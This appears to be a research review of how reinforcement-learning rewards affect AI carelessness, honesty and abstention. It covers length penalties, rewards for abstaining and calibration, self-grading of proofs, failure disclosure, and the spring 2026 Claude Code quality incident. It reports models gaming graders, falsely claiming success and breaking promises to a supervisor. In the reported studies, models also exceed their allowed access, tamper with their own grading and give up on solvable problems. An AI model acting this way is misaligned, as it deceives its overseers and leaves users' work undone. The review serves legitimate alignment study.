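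The same check is less worthwhile after a long solution. At 1,000 tokens, checking lowers the reward for a right answer from 0.9 to 0.8, so it raises the expected reward only if it makes a right answer more than 1.125 times as likely. At 8,000 tokens, it lowers the reward from 0.2 to 0.1, so it must make a right answer more than twice as likely. Past 10,000 tokens, a right answer earns less than a wrong one. Developers can choose a smaller γ, but any fixed value reduces rewards most on problems that need long solutions.

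### Brevity that costs accuracy and brevity that doesn't

Three papers from 2026 compare a fixed penalty with one that adjusts to the problem or to how useful each part of the answer is. Each cell gives accuracy and average length in tokens.

| Experiment | Test | RL without a length penalty | Fixed penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | GSM8K (school word problems) | 85.1%, 1,921 | 76.1%, 421 | 85.0%, 1,211 |
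| Peng and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 25.0%, 11,202 | 23.3%, 10,160 | 26.5%, 9,616 |
| Li and colleagues | MATH-500 | 85.7%, 2,594 | 83.7%, 1,276 | 86.5%, 1,597 |
| Li and colleagues | AIME 2024 | 32.5%, 8,027 | 25.2%, 3,264 | 33.9%, 4,915 |
| Li and colleagues | AIME 2025 | 24.3%, 7,602 | 20.6%, 2,702 | 23.3%, 4,627 |
| Pardinas and colleagues | MMLU-Pro (general knowledge and reasoning) | Not tested | 75.6%, 1,500 | 77.3%, 1,900 |
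| Pardinas and colleagues | AIME 2025 | Not tested | 71.7%, 11,100 | 78.3%, 11,300 |

The first row shows how a length penalty can produce careless errors. These are school problems, and before any of this training the model solved 81.2% of them. With the fixed penalty, it wrote about a quarter as much and solved fewer. A second model, which had already had some RL, lost ten points on the same problems compared with the run without a penalty, and its answers shrank to 224 tokens. (The runs with and without the penalty used slightly different RL methods, so the penalty may not explain the whole gap.)

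Peng and colleagues' own penalty grows with the share of attempts that get the problem right, so it is weak on hard problems and strong on easy ones. When they removed this adjustment, accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 26.5% to 21.9%, the same as before training. Accuracy on the easier MATH problems didn't fall. The AIME has only 30 problems, so a drop of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, but the result fits the arithmetic above.

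Peng and colleagues' other explanation for why fixed penalties do harm has less support. RL methods of this kind compare each attempt with the average for its group. Wrong answers score zero and lower that average, and they argue that this makes the length penalty on right answers excessive. If so, comparing right answers only with one another should make answers longer. In their experiment, answers to the MATH problems instead got shorter, averaging 3,248 tokens with this change and 3,973 without it.

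In *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) vary the length penalty across the steps of a single answer. They divide the model's reasoning into steps of about 350 tokens and measure how much each step raises the probability the model assigns to the right answer. Most steps barely raise it. They penalize a right answer only if it is longer than the median right answer to the same problem, and they apply most of the penalty to the least useful steps.

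Averaged over five mathematics tests, this stepwise penalty gave 53.4% accuracy with 3,486 tokens. Spreading the same penalty evenly over the steps gave the same accuracy with 4,676 tokens, so the almost 1,200 extra tokens were padding. When Li and colleagues gave the stepwise signal more weight, the model cut padding first, and its answers to MATH-500 shrank from 3,374 to 1,868 tokens while accuracy stayed above 87%. At about twice that weight, accuracy began to drop, especially on the AIME problems.

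Measuring usefulness this way makes a check that finds no error look like padding, because it hardly changes the probability of the right answer. Yet the same check might have caught a slip in another attempt. This did little harm in mathematics, but it could matter more in tasks where errors are rare and serious.

In *Apriel-Reasoner*, Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026) trained the largest model in this group, with 15 billion weights, on mathematics, code, instructions, logic puzzles and function calls. They penalize length only as an answer nears the limit. In the adjusted version, they multiply the penalty on a right answer by the model's success rate on that problem, so a right answer to a problem solved in a quarter of attempts gets a quarter of the penalty. The adjustment raised accuracy on the hardest AIME problems from 10% to 22%. The 1.7-point gap on MMLU-Pro is more reliable,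 because it represents about 200 of that test's 12,032 questions.

After training, Apriel-Reasoner used about as many reasoning steps on AIME problems as the model it started from, but 35% fewer tokens per step in its right answers.

Training a model to be brief can also reduce accuracy less than prompting it to be brief. In Ling, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*, a prompt to write as little as possible cut a 7-billion-weight model's accuracy on school problems from 92.6% to 87.7%, with answers of 619 tokens. Training with a bonus for short right answers shortened answers to 218 tokens, with 90.1% accuracy.

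A length penalty lowers accuracy when it makes answers shorter than the problem requires, which can happen on easy problems as well as hard ones. It mostly removes padding when it exempts hard problems or applies only to length beyond what other correct answers needed. The graders in these experiments, however, had the correct answers to compare against. With a weaker grader, the same penalty would remove more of the checking, as in the earlier illustration.

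### Rewarding "I don't know"

The simplest reward gives zero for both errors and abstentions, so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Mohamadi and colleagues cite several studies in which reasoning models trained this way were worse at abstaining than the models they came from. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) named this side effect the "hallucination tax".

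Telling a model that errors are heavily penalized may not fix this. Mohamadi and colleagues tried it on 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. On 1,273 medical exam questions, no model abstained at any penalty, across about 70,000 answers in total. Their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. With a deduction of 100 points per error, even a model with a 6% error rate averages about −5 points a question, while declining every question would score zero.

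The models did respond to stated penalties on GPQA, a graduate-level science test. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of questions when no penalty was stated and on 20.8% when an error carried a 100-point penalty. So instructions can have some effect when the questions are hard enough, at least in some models.

Mohamadi and colleagues also quote DeepSeek-V3's reasoning on a question about two people's salaries. The model called the question ambiguous, drafted "I don't know" as the safest reply, and then answered 99,076.92, which they count as wrong. The example is weaker than it looks, because the model gave a defensible answer to an unclear question. The first salary was 40,000, which was 30% more than the second, and it rose by 40%. If both salaries rose by 40%, the total is 99,076.92.

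Their remedy, Reinforced Hesitation, uses the same scoring rule as a training reward, deducting *w* for a wrong answer. They trained separate copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the harder MATH problems and separate copies of Qwen3-1.7B on medical questions, changing only *w* between copies of each model.

| *w* | Confidence needed to answer | MATH: right / abstained / wrong | Medical: right / abstained / wrong |
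|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 88.5% / 0.1% / 11.4% | 50.1% / 0.0% / 49.9% |
| 1 | 50% | 87.6% / 6.1% / 6.3% | 31.9% / 46.2% / 21.9% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% / 8.2% / 6.1% | 15.9% / 78.9% / 5.2% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% / 13.0% / 5.2% | 6.3% / 92.8% / 0.9% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% / 34.4% / 2.8% | Abstained on 99.6% |

In mathematics, a penalty of 1 removed almost half of the wrong answers and less than one right answer in a hundred. In medicine, the same penalty removed 28 wrong answers in a hundred, but also 18 right ones. This may be because a model can often detect when a calculation isn't working out, but has less to go on when it has only partly learned a fact.

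The medical experiment also provides the cleanest comparison between instructions and training. Before Mohamadi and colleagues trained the model with any penalty for errors, they told it that it would lose either 1 point or 5 points for each error. It abstained on 6.6% of questions with the 1-point penalty and 5.9% with the 5-point penalty, so stating a higher penalty did not increase abstention. Training with those penalties produced abstention rates of 46% and 93%. This is strong evidence that the reward, not the model's ability, determined whether it abstained.

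No copy got more answers right than the one trained with *w* = 0. The penalties made errors less common by making the models answer less often. This would be expected without a length penalty to discourage checking, because the models could already check as much as the token limit allowed, and a harsher penalty for errors gave them little further reason to do so.

### When abstention becomes giving up

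A model that abstains too readily also leaves work undone. On MATH, the copy trained with *w* = 10 abstained at least half the time on 878 of 2,538 problems. The copy trained without a penalty solved those problems in 75% of its attempts. Abstaining on most of them is still correct under a reward that favors answering only at 91% confidence or higher, but a user who wanted the problems solved might well call it lazy.

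Some abstentions are harder to defend. Mohamadi and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment on logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The copy trained without a penalty solved one of these puzzles in every attempt, while the copy trained with *w* = 10 abstained on it 72% of the time. In one attempt, the second copy followed the same reasoning as the first but abstained one step before the solution, and its output gave the time spent and the puzzle's complexity as reasons. With *w* = 20, the model ended up abstaining on everything.

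Mohamadi and colleagues read and sorted 44 abstentions, and in 59% of them the model gave time or effort as the reason. The models may only have been repeating the prompt, which included an instruction to abstain if they couldn't reach an answer within the token limit. Mohamadi and colleagues also kept asking the copy trained with *w* = 1 until it gave an answer, up to 64 times. Its share of right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, and its share of abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%. About three-quarters of its abstentions had been on puzzles it could solve.

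They also tried to train a single model to adapt to the stakes by drawing *w* at random for each MATH problem and stating it in the prompt. The model abstained more often as the stated penalty rose, but its abstention rate varied by only 8 percentage points, compared with 34 across the separately trained copies. A model trained with a constant *w* of 3.6, the average of the random values, did slightly better. So even when the reward depended on the stated stakes, the model mostly learned a single level of caution.

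### Rewarding accurate confidence

Instead of learning when to abstain, a model can learn to say how sure it is and leave the decision to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a reward for this in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026). The model states its confidence *q* along with its answer, and a score for calibration is added to the usual reward for being right. If the answer is right with probability *p*, the calibration part is on average proportional to

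2*pq* − *q*².

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence *q* equals *p*, the probability that the answer is right. A model that is right 70% of the time gets an average of 0.49 with an output confidence of 70% and 0.40 with 100%, so overstating its confidence lowers its reward.

Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B this way and counted an answer only if its stated confidence exceeded the threshold for each *w*. With *w* = 1, the model got 87.3% right and 7.4% wrong, close to the 87.6% and 6.3% from Reinforced Hesitation. With *w* = 10, the two methods had similar error rates, but the confidence-trained model got only 42.7% right, compared with 62.9% for Reinforced Hesitation. Raising the threshold from 67% to 83% barely changed the confidence-trained model's results, which suggests that it rarely stated a confidence between those values.

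The comparison comes from the developers of the competing method, so a better-tuned version of Reinforced Hesitation might do better. Rewarding confidence is also more practical, because one model can serve users with different tolerances for error, while Reinforced Hesitation needs a separately trained copy for each tolerance.

### Small models as stand-ins

The models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 15 billion weights. The rewards are calculated the same way at any size, so a fixed length penalty can make an unchecked answer score higher in a frontier model too. But the penalty's effect on accuracy may vary with size. Ling and colleagues used the same form of bonus for short right answers on two sizes of one model family. On school problems, the smaller model improved from 76.5% to 86.3% as its answers got shorter, while the larger one fell from 92.6% to 90.1%. If the effect can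 change direction between 1.5 and 7 billion weights, neither result is a good guide to its size in a frontier model.

The tasks also differ greatly from reviewing 80 files. Nearly all of them end in a single answer that a program can check, and none rewards a model for falsely reporting that it finished the work. Mohamadi and colleagues point out that developers of frontier reasoning models don't document their reward functions. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether those rewards are more like the fixed penalties that caused careless errors or the adjusted ones that mostly removed padding.

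## Training experiments on self-checking, admitting failure and pleasing the grader

A grader that sees only the final answer can't reward a model for finding a fault in its own reasoning, or for admitting one it couldn't fix. Other experiments come closer to the case of the 80 files. In some, the grader reads the whole solution and the model's own assessment of it. In others, researchers track how often a model admits failure when doing so doesn't affect its reward.

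Such training can lead a model to make fewer errors or to admit more of the errors it makes, but these two improvements don't always occur together. The agent with 80 files might open more of them, or it might still open only 11 but report that, so the user could at least send it back for the rest.

### Paying a model to mark its own proof

Mathematical proofs suit this kind of experiment because a proof with a right conclusion can still be invalid. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) report that models rewarded only for right final answers still write invalid proofs and often accept flawed ones as valid. Their own proof-writing model, when it had to write and assess a proof in one reply, also tended to declare the proof correct even where a separate checking model easily found flaws. But it could improve a proof once the checking model had pointed out the faults.

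Training began with the checking model, or verifier. Mathematicians scored a sample of proofs, giving 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or gaps, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. The verifier then learned by reinforcement learning to list a proof's faults and predict its score, with a reward based on how close the prediction was to the mathematicians' score.

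The verifier could earn this reward in full by giving a bad proof the right score but listing faults that weren't there. Shao and colleagues therefore trained another model, the meta-verifier, to rate whether the listed faults existed and justified the score. When they multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, the average rating of its reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's proof scores stayed as accurate as before.

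Then they trained the proof writer. It writes a proof, reviews it and gives itself a score. For a reply in the right format,

reward = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s′* − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s′* is the score the model gives itself, and *m* is the meta-verifier's rating of the self-review. If *m* is 1 throughout, the rewards are as follows.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Model's score for itself | Reward |
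|---|---|---|
| 1 (sound) | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 (sound) | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 (minor errors) | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 (fatal flaw) | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fatal flaw earns 0.24 more than hiding it. Repairing the flaw earns another 0.76, so the model gains most by finding and fixing its errors before it finishes.

The rule still allows considerable overconfidence. Suppose a proof is either sound or fatally flawed, and the model thinks it is sound with probability *p*. If *m* is again 1, a self-score of 1 adds 0.24*p* to the average reward, a self-score of 0 adds 0.24(1 − *p*), and a self-score of 0.5 adds 0.12 in either case. The model therefore does best by calling the proof sound whenever *p* is above one half. A model that is 60% sure of each of its proofs would call them all sound and be wrong about 40% of them. Damani and colleagues' calibration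 reward avoids this because a model earns the most by stating its actual confidence.

### Better proofs, and better judgement of them

After training, the model could use its own reviews to improve its proofs. Shao and colleagues gave it 31 problems from the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and let it revise each proof until it gave itself a perfect score or had made eight attempts. They repeated this 32 times per problem. Allowing more attempts substantially raised the average quality of the final proofs, and the proofs the model rated best were much better than the average. These results suggest that the model repaired many of its errors and that its self-ratings were informative. However, the verifier that marked these proofs had also supplied the training reward.

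Human experts marked the model's competition answers. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. But these results don't show how carefully the model works in a single attempt, because they came from a large search. For each problem it began with 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, which is 4,096 reviews before the first revision, and it could continue for 16 rounds.

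It is also hard to say how much of the improvement came from the incentive. Shao and colleagues describe the earlier overclaiming but give no rate for it, and they report no comparison with a copy trained on the proof score alone. In each round of training, the proof writer started from the verifier's weights, so it had already learned to find faults in proofs. In terms of the checking illustration, the training raised *d*, the chance that a check finds a slip, and also increased the penalty for unrepaired slips. Training a second copy from the same weights, but without the 0.24 weight on self-assessment, would help to separate these two effects.

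Checking that appears in a model's reasoning may also do very little. The review *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) cites some studies that found reflection keeps reasoning from collapsing and others that found it superficial. One study offers a way to reconcile these findings. It found that reflection mostly confirms the answer the model already has, but that training on examples containing reflection improves the model's first attempts. How often a model writes that it is checking is therefore a poor measure of how carefully it checks.

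### Admissions that the reward ignores

Most RL doesn't reward models for admitting failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) at Stanford and Anthropic studied what happens to such admissions when they go unrewarded. Their main task was Countdown, in which the model must combine four numbers to reach a target, using each number once. Given 3, 4, 6 and 10 and the target 40, it could answer 10 × 3 + 6 + 4. A program can check each answer exactly, so the researchers could be certain which attempts failed.

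In most of the experiments, the model first learned from examples to report when an attempt had failed. It was then trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only solving the problem. Feng and colleagues measured failure disclosure, the share of failed attempts in which the model acknowledged the failure. They left out attempts that never finished and counted failures in an invalid format as undisclosed. A model that didn't disclose a failure either stopped without comment or presented the wrong answer as correct.

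They repeated the whole training many times. The ranges below run from the lowest result to the highest.

| Model and what changed between runs | Runs | Problems solved | Failures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, different random seeds | 20 | 34–49% | 26–90% |
| OLMo-2-1B, different random seeds | 20 | 38–49% | 7–90% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, same seed, different rounding errors | 6 | 33–46% | 19–85% |
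| Qwen2.5-32B, asked in the prompt to report failure | 8 | 30–62% | 6–63% |

(The 32-billion-weight model used a different wording for its reports, and the automatic detector probably missed many. An estimate based on blind reading puts its range at 17% to 100%.)

In the first row, disclosure varied 3.9 times as much as the solve rate, which is why Feng and colleagues call disclosure unstable. A developer who repeats the training will get a model about as good at arithmetic, but it may leave most of its failures undisclosed instead of reporting them. A benchmark that records only solved problems won't show this difference.

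Disclosure rose in ten of the 20 RL runs and fell in the other ten. The Qwen2.5-1.5B model disclosed 67.7% of its failures before RL and an average of 62.8% after 300 training steps. If RL on right answers generally taught models to hide their failures, disclosure should have fallen in nearly all the runs.

### How small differences grow

For the runs in the third row of the table, Feng and colleagues kept the seed, data and reward the same but divided the work differently between steps of the computation. Disclosure varied between 19% and 85% as a result. The change would have had no effect in exact arithmetic, but computers round the results of long sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. When they repeated a run with the same division of work too, they got an identical model in all five tests.

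Random sampling can also change a run's outcome late in training. In another experiment, the researchers saved the full training state at step 150 and continued from it ten times with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten runs ended with disclosure rates from 11% to 88%. The spread was usually much smaller, with a median standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

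The explanation seems to be that the reward did not favor either reporting or hiding failure, so small chance differences between runs determined which the model did. To test this, Feng and colleagues taught the model the phrase "Thanks for the question" without tying it to anything in the prompt. After RL, its frequency ranged from 0 to 90% across runs. They then taught the model to use the phrase only when the prompt ended with one of two markers. At step 300, 19 of 20 runs still followed that rule perfectly, even though the reward still did not depend on the phrase.

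One part of RL works against honest reports, even when the grader is perfectly accurate. Honest admissions of failure appear only in failed attempts, and RL makes all the text of low-scoring attempts less likely, including the admission as well as the bad arithmetic. This penalty worked against disclosure in all 517 groups of attempts that Feng and colleagues examined. When they shielded the report from the penalty in three pairs of runs, disclosure rose by an average of 19 percentage points. Larger experiments didn't show that shielding reliably made disclosure more consistent, so the penalty may lower disclosure without explaining why it varies between runs.

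A model's silence about a failure also doesn't show whether it was aware of the failure. In Countdown, the models nearly always reached a point where a report could have begun, but differed in whether they made one. Adding the blank line that usually came before a report made admissions more frequent and more consistent. Adding a message that the verifier had found the answer wrong made them no more consistent than the blank line alone. This is specific to one response format, and other formats had a different weak point. Still, a tester who asks an agent whether its work is complete may only be cueing a report that the agent would otherwise have left out.

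These experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and smaller tests with Gemma and Phi models did not show the same large spread. If frontier models do show a similar spread, a new version that reports unfinished work as done could have come from the same training as an honest version, rather than from a worse grader.

### Preserving admissions or paying for them

Feng and colleagues reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its original behaviour in failed attempts. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on Countdown, this roughly halved the spread in disclosure but left the average about the same. The penalty also lowered the solve rate, somewhat on Countdown and by about 8 points on a second task, finding shortest paths.

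With a 7-billion-weight model, the results were better in both respects. Across 19 pairs of runs, the penalty reduced false claims of success from 27% to 14% of failures, and silent failures from 21% to 2%. The model therefore disclosed about 84% of its failures, compared with 52% without the penalty. The solve rate rose by about 7 percentage points. Feng and colleagues warn against taking this as a rule for larger models, since it comes from one model on one task.

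The more direct remedy is to reward honest reports. Joglekar and colleagues did this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), using a reward for honest reporting separate from the task reward, and Feng and colleagues cite this work as evidence that such rewards can be effective. In their own coding experiments, Feng and colleagues found that a direct reward could restore reporting, but only while the model still reported failures occasionally, because RL can't reinforce behavior that never appears in the model's attempts.

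Rewarding honesty separately from the task matters when an honest report of partial work would otherwise score less than a false report of complete work. An agent that opened 11 files and reported 11 would then earn full marks for the report but few for the job. This removes the advantage of lying, provided the grader can compare the report with a log. The honesty reward alone gives the agent no reason to open any more files. DeepSeek's formula also encourages the model to repair its faults, because the verifier penalises those left unrepaired.

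### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model might write honest reports only because it expects the grader to reward them. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a model that seeks the grader's approval behaves the same as one that does what the developer intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and Apollo Research, distinguished these two motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what models believed about their graders. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on those beliefs.

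They began with harmless points of programming style, such as whether to write text in single or double quotation marks. A language model generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which OpenAI's automatic grader rewarded one style and another authority wanted the opposite. That other authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Højmark and colleagues trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. The measure for a style *f* is then

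grader gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f*) − (rate of *f* when the other authority wants *f*).

If the first copy uses double quotation marks in 80% of its programs and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities has a gap of zero. The experiment needs an opposing authority because a model that learns only that graders like double quotation marks may infer that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues train the beliefs into the model rather than stating them in the prompt, because a capable model may recognise such a statement as a test.

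They applied this method to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a long RL run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. Each copy needed 36 further training runs to cover the combinations of style and authority. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early copies to the late ones against each of the three other authorities. Gaps between those three changed comparatively little.

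The same method can be applied to honesty instead of style. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but the job then turns out to be impossible without it. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
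|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it had seen any of the documents, the late copy's rate was already close to the 87% it showed when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing. A second test, about falsifying reports to a regulator, also showed a small difference in the early copy and a large one in the late copy.

The late copies may simply have learned the documents better. The flat results for the other authorities don't rule this out, because a model with no preference between users and a European law would show no gap however well it had learned the documents. Højmark and colleagues examined this and several other explanations for the growth and judged none adequate. When they tested the method on models with known preferences, it usually identified the authority they had trained a model to please, though a model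 trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader in three of four tests. In a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack, the average gap for one style was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original. For a similar pair based on Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points, compared with 2.

This is good evidence that a production training run made a model more responsive to what it believed about its grader. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a similar shift during capabilities-focused RL, towards following hints about the reward over direct instructions. The o3 that OpenAI sold may not have behaved this way, because the tested copies had no safety training.

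### Training on tasks that reward cheating

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic trained an Opus-class model on 80 of the company's RL environments (tasks with their graders) where they knew a model could earn a high score by cheating. They wanted to approximate a normal training run at a company that had made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

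The model learned to cheat on these tasks. In simulated security tests it went much further, breaking rules about which systems it could touch and trying to obtain the answers or interfere with its own grading. Before this training, the model never made such unauthorised attacks. After it, the model's reasoning focused strongly on satisfying the grader or scoring well.

The model appeared aligned in tests that had no clear grader or where misconduct would not earn a high score. Qi and colleagues also found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or gain reward beyond the current task. They warn that ordinary alignment tests would hardly have distinguished it from a well-behaved model.

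A grader that accepts bad work therefore doesn't always produce a model that works badly everywhere. This model appears to have learned to seek a high score mainly where it could get one. The result is limited evidence about carelessness, because "aligned" here means that the model avoided misconduct. A model that avoids misconduct, such as breaking into a server, can still make careless errors, such as forgetting to open 69 files.

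### Cheating and carelessness

Grader-seeking convincingly explains at least some cheating. Changing what the late copy of o3 believed about its grader changed how often it broke a promise. Redwood Research's post *Towards understanding score-seeking in LLMs* reports that newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, also appear to reward-hack because it raises their score.

The experiment with quotation marks is the best reason to suspect that trying to please the grader also contributes to ordinary carelessness. The choice of quotation marks matters little and tests don't check it, yet copies of o3 from late in training still tended to follow the grader's supposed preference. If beliefs about graders can affect such small details, they could also affect whether an agent reads a whole file. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model may behave this way in jobs that resemble its training environments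 even if it doesn't in casual conversation. A long coding job for a customer may well resemble one. However, the growth in the grader gap was smaller and less certain on the test of ordinary programming exercises than on most of the other tests they discuss.

There are also many careless errors that grader-seeking can't explain. A grader-seeking model should be most careful with the parts of its output that seem most likely to be graded. But in the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, models got running totals wrong even though those totals were the only thing to grade. The same goes for the wrong sums in Countdown.

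A bad grader can also encourage careless work without producing a model that reasons about graders. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) found that automatic tests accepted at least one incorrect repair for about 28% of 49 coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified and for 5 of 20 from R2E-Gym, another collection. Those tests may still reject most other wrong repairs, so these figures don't mean that a quarter of bad work passes. But when careless work does pass, RL reinforces it, whether or not the model reasons about why it scored well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the study by Højmark and colleagues, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests to be skipped. The model could have learned this as a narrow habit without ever reasoning about its reward.

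The difference matters to a user who tells the model they will inspect every line. This warning won't change a habit, but a grader-seeking model may respond by working more carefully, or only by making the inspected lines look better.

Højmark and colleagues' method could strengthen the proposed test on the 80 files, which varies whether the agent expects the grader to check a log of opened files. The agent may not believe a line in the instructions, so two copies of it would instead be trained on fictional documents. One copy would learn that the grader checks the log while users care only about the report, and the other would learn the reverse. If both copies still opened only 11 files, they might just have failed to recall the documents during the job, as models often did in some of Højmark and colleagues' tests.

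## Claude Code in spring 2026: more careless work from an unchanged model

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that the agent had become forgetful and rushed its work. Fortune (2026) reported that several had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model and none in the model itself.

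This was a natural experiment, because conditions changed for reasons unrelated to research and the results before and after can be compared. The comparison is messy because the changes overlapped and affected different groups of users, and Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.7, on the same day as the third change. But by Anthropic's account, anyone who used Opus 4.6 throughout March and April was using the same weights under several different conditions.

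### Three changes in seven weeks

| Change | In force | Anthropic's reason | Models affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | Long waits at high effort | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier thinking | 26 March to 10 April | Faster, cheaper return to idle sessions | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Word limit in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Opus 4.7 wrote too much | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

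At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort was slightly less accurate and much faster on most tasks. The company announced medium as the new default in a dialog box and later added a notice at startup, but most users didn't change the setting. After enough of them complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic restored the old default.

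The effort setting controls more than thinking. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Effort*, a model at lower effort makes fewer tool calls (such as requests to open a file or run a command) and goes straight to action. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, adds that effort controls how many files the model reads, how much it verifies and how far it gets before it asks the user something. Hallie, who works on Claude Code, advises users to switch to a more capable model if Claude clearly tried and still failed, and to raise the effort if it skipped a file, didn't run the tests or abandoned a job partway. Anthropic therefore expects lower effort to produce the kind of errors that users call lazy.

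The second change deleted the model's old thinking more often than Anthropic intended. Claude Code normally keeps the model's thinking in the conversation so that the model can see on later turns why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to delete old thinking once per session, when a user came back after more than an hour, because by then its servers had discarded their stored copy of the conversation and would have to process all of it again. A bug repeated the deletion on every later turn and kept only the latest block of thinking. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, the bug deleted even the current turn's thinking. The agent kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it repeat itself and make odd choices.

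Anthropic described these stale sessions as a corner case, but Willison (2026) used them routinely. He had 11 of them open after closing dozens more, and estimated that he did more prompting in stale sessions than in new ones.

The third change was an addition to the system prompt, the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to the model. The addition limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal tests showed no loss in performance. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests and removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

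That comparison is the best controlled of the three because only the instructions differed. But it uses only one test from a larger set, so some of the drop may be due to chance, although a similar drop in two models makes that less likely. Anthropic also says the limit caused harm in combination with other changes to the prompt.

### A trade-off, lost information and pressure for brevity

Anthropic made a speed–accuracy trade-off when it lowered the default effort, and now calls that trade-off the wrong one. The model's ability and the rewards from its training did not change.

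The deletion bug is closest to a capability limit, though the software imposed it. A model can't act on reasons it can no longer see, and raising the effort setting wouldn't bring them back. Astra had much the same problem on ARC-AGI-3 when its software didn't preserve its earlier reasoning. Deleting old thinking doesn't always do harm, and it may even have helped in the running totals of Sinha and colleagues by keeping earlier errors from spreading. But a model can recompute a running total from the words in the conversation, while an agent often can't tell from an edit to a program why it made that edit.

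InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* quotes a commenter who suspected that Anthropic cleared idle sessions to save money and used waiting times as an excuse. Saving either time or money would have been a trade-off, but Anthropic intended a much smaller one than the bug caused.

The word limit pushed the model to be brief, as a length penalty does, but through an instruction instead of a reward. It didn't limit thinking tokens. It may have made the work worse because the model can use the text between tool calls, which stays in the conversation, as notes, and 25 words leave little room for them. The model may also have taken the limit as a sign that the user wanted quick work. Anthropic's tests don't distinguish between these possibilities.

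### How much software alone can change

Only Anthropic can confirm that the weights stayed the same. However, a controlled study suggests that software changes can affect an agent's work even when the model is unchanged. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) ran one fixed Qwen model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, an open coding agent. They tested each release twice on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The share solved ranged from 23% to 39% across releases, with no significant trend over time.

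Some of that range is due to chance. The two attempts at a problem had different outcomes about 12% of the time, which implies that chance alone would spread the scores of 35 equally good releases over roughly 10 percentage points. The observed spread was 16 points, so the software probably accounts for part of it, but a high score for one release is weak evidence that the release is better.

Token use also rose, from an average of 391,000 per problem in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, without a significant gain in problems solved. One release used 52% more tokens than the version from the day before and solved exactly the same share of problems. Using more tokens doesn't always make an agent more careful. In this study, the agent used 2.7 times as many tokens on problems it failed as on those it solved.

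Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that every harmful change they examined had passed the project's automatic checks. Anthropic's deletion bug also got past code reviews, automated tests and daily use by the company's own staff. Such tests usually check whether the software runs as designed, and an agent can run normally while reading fewer files.

### An audit of 6,852 sessions

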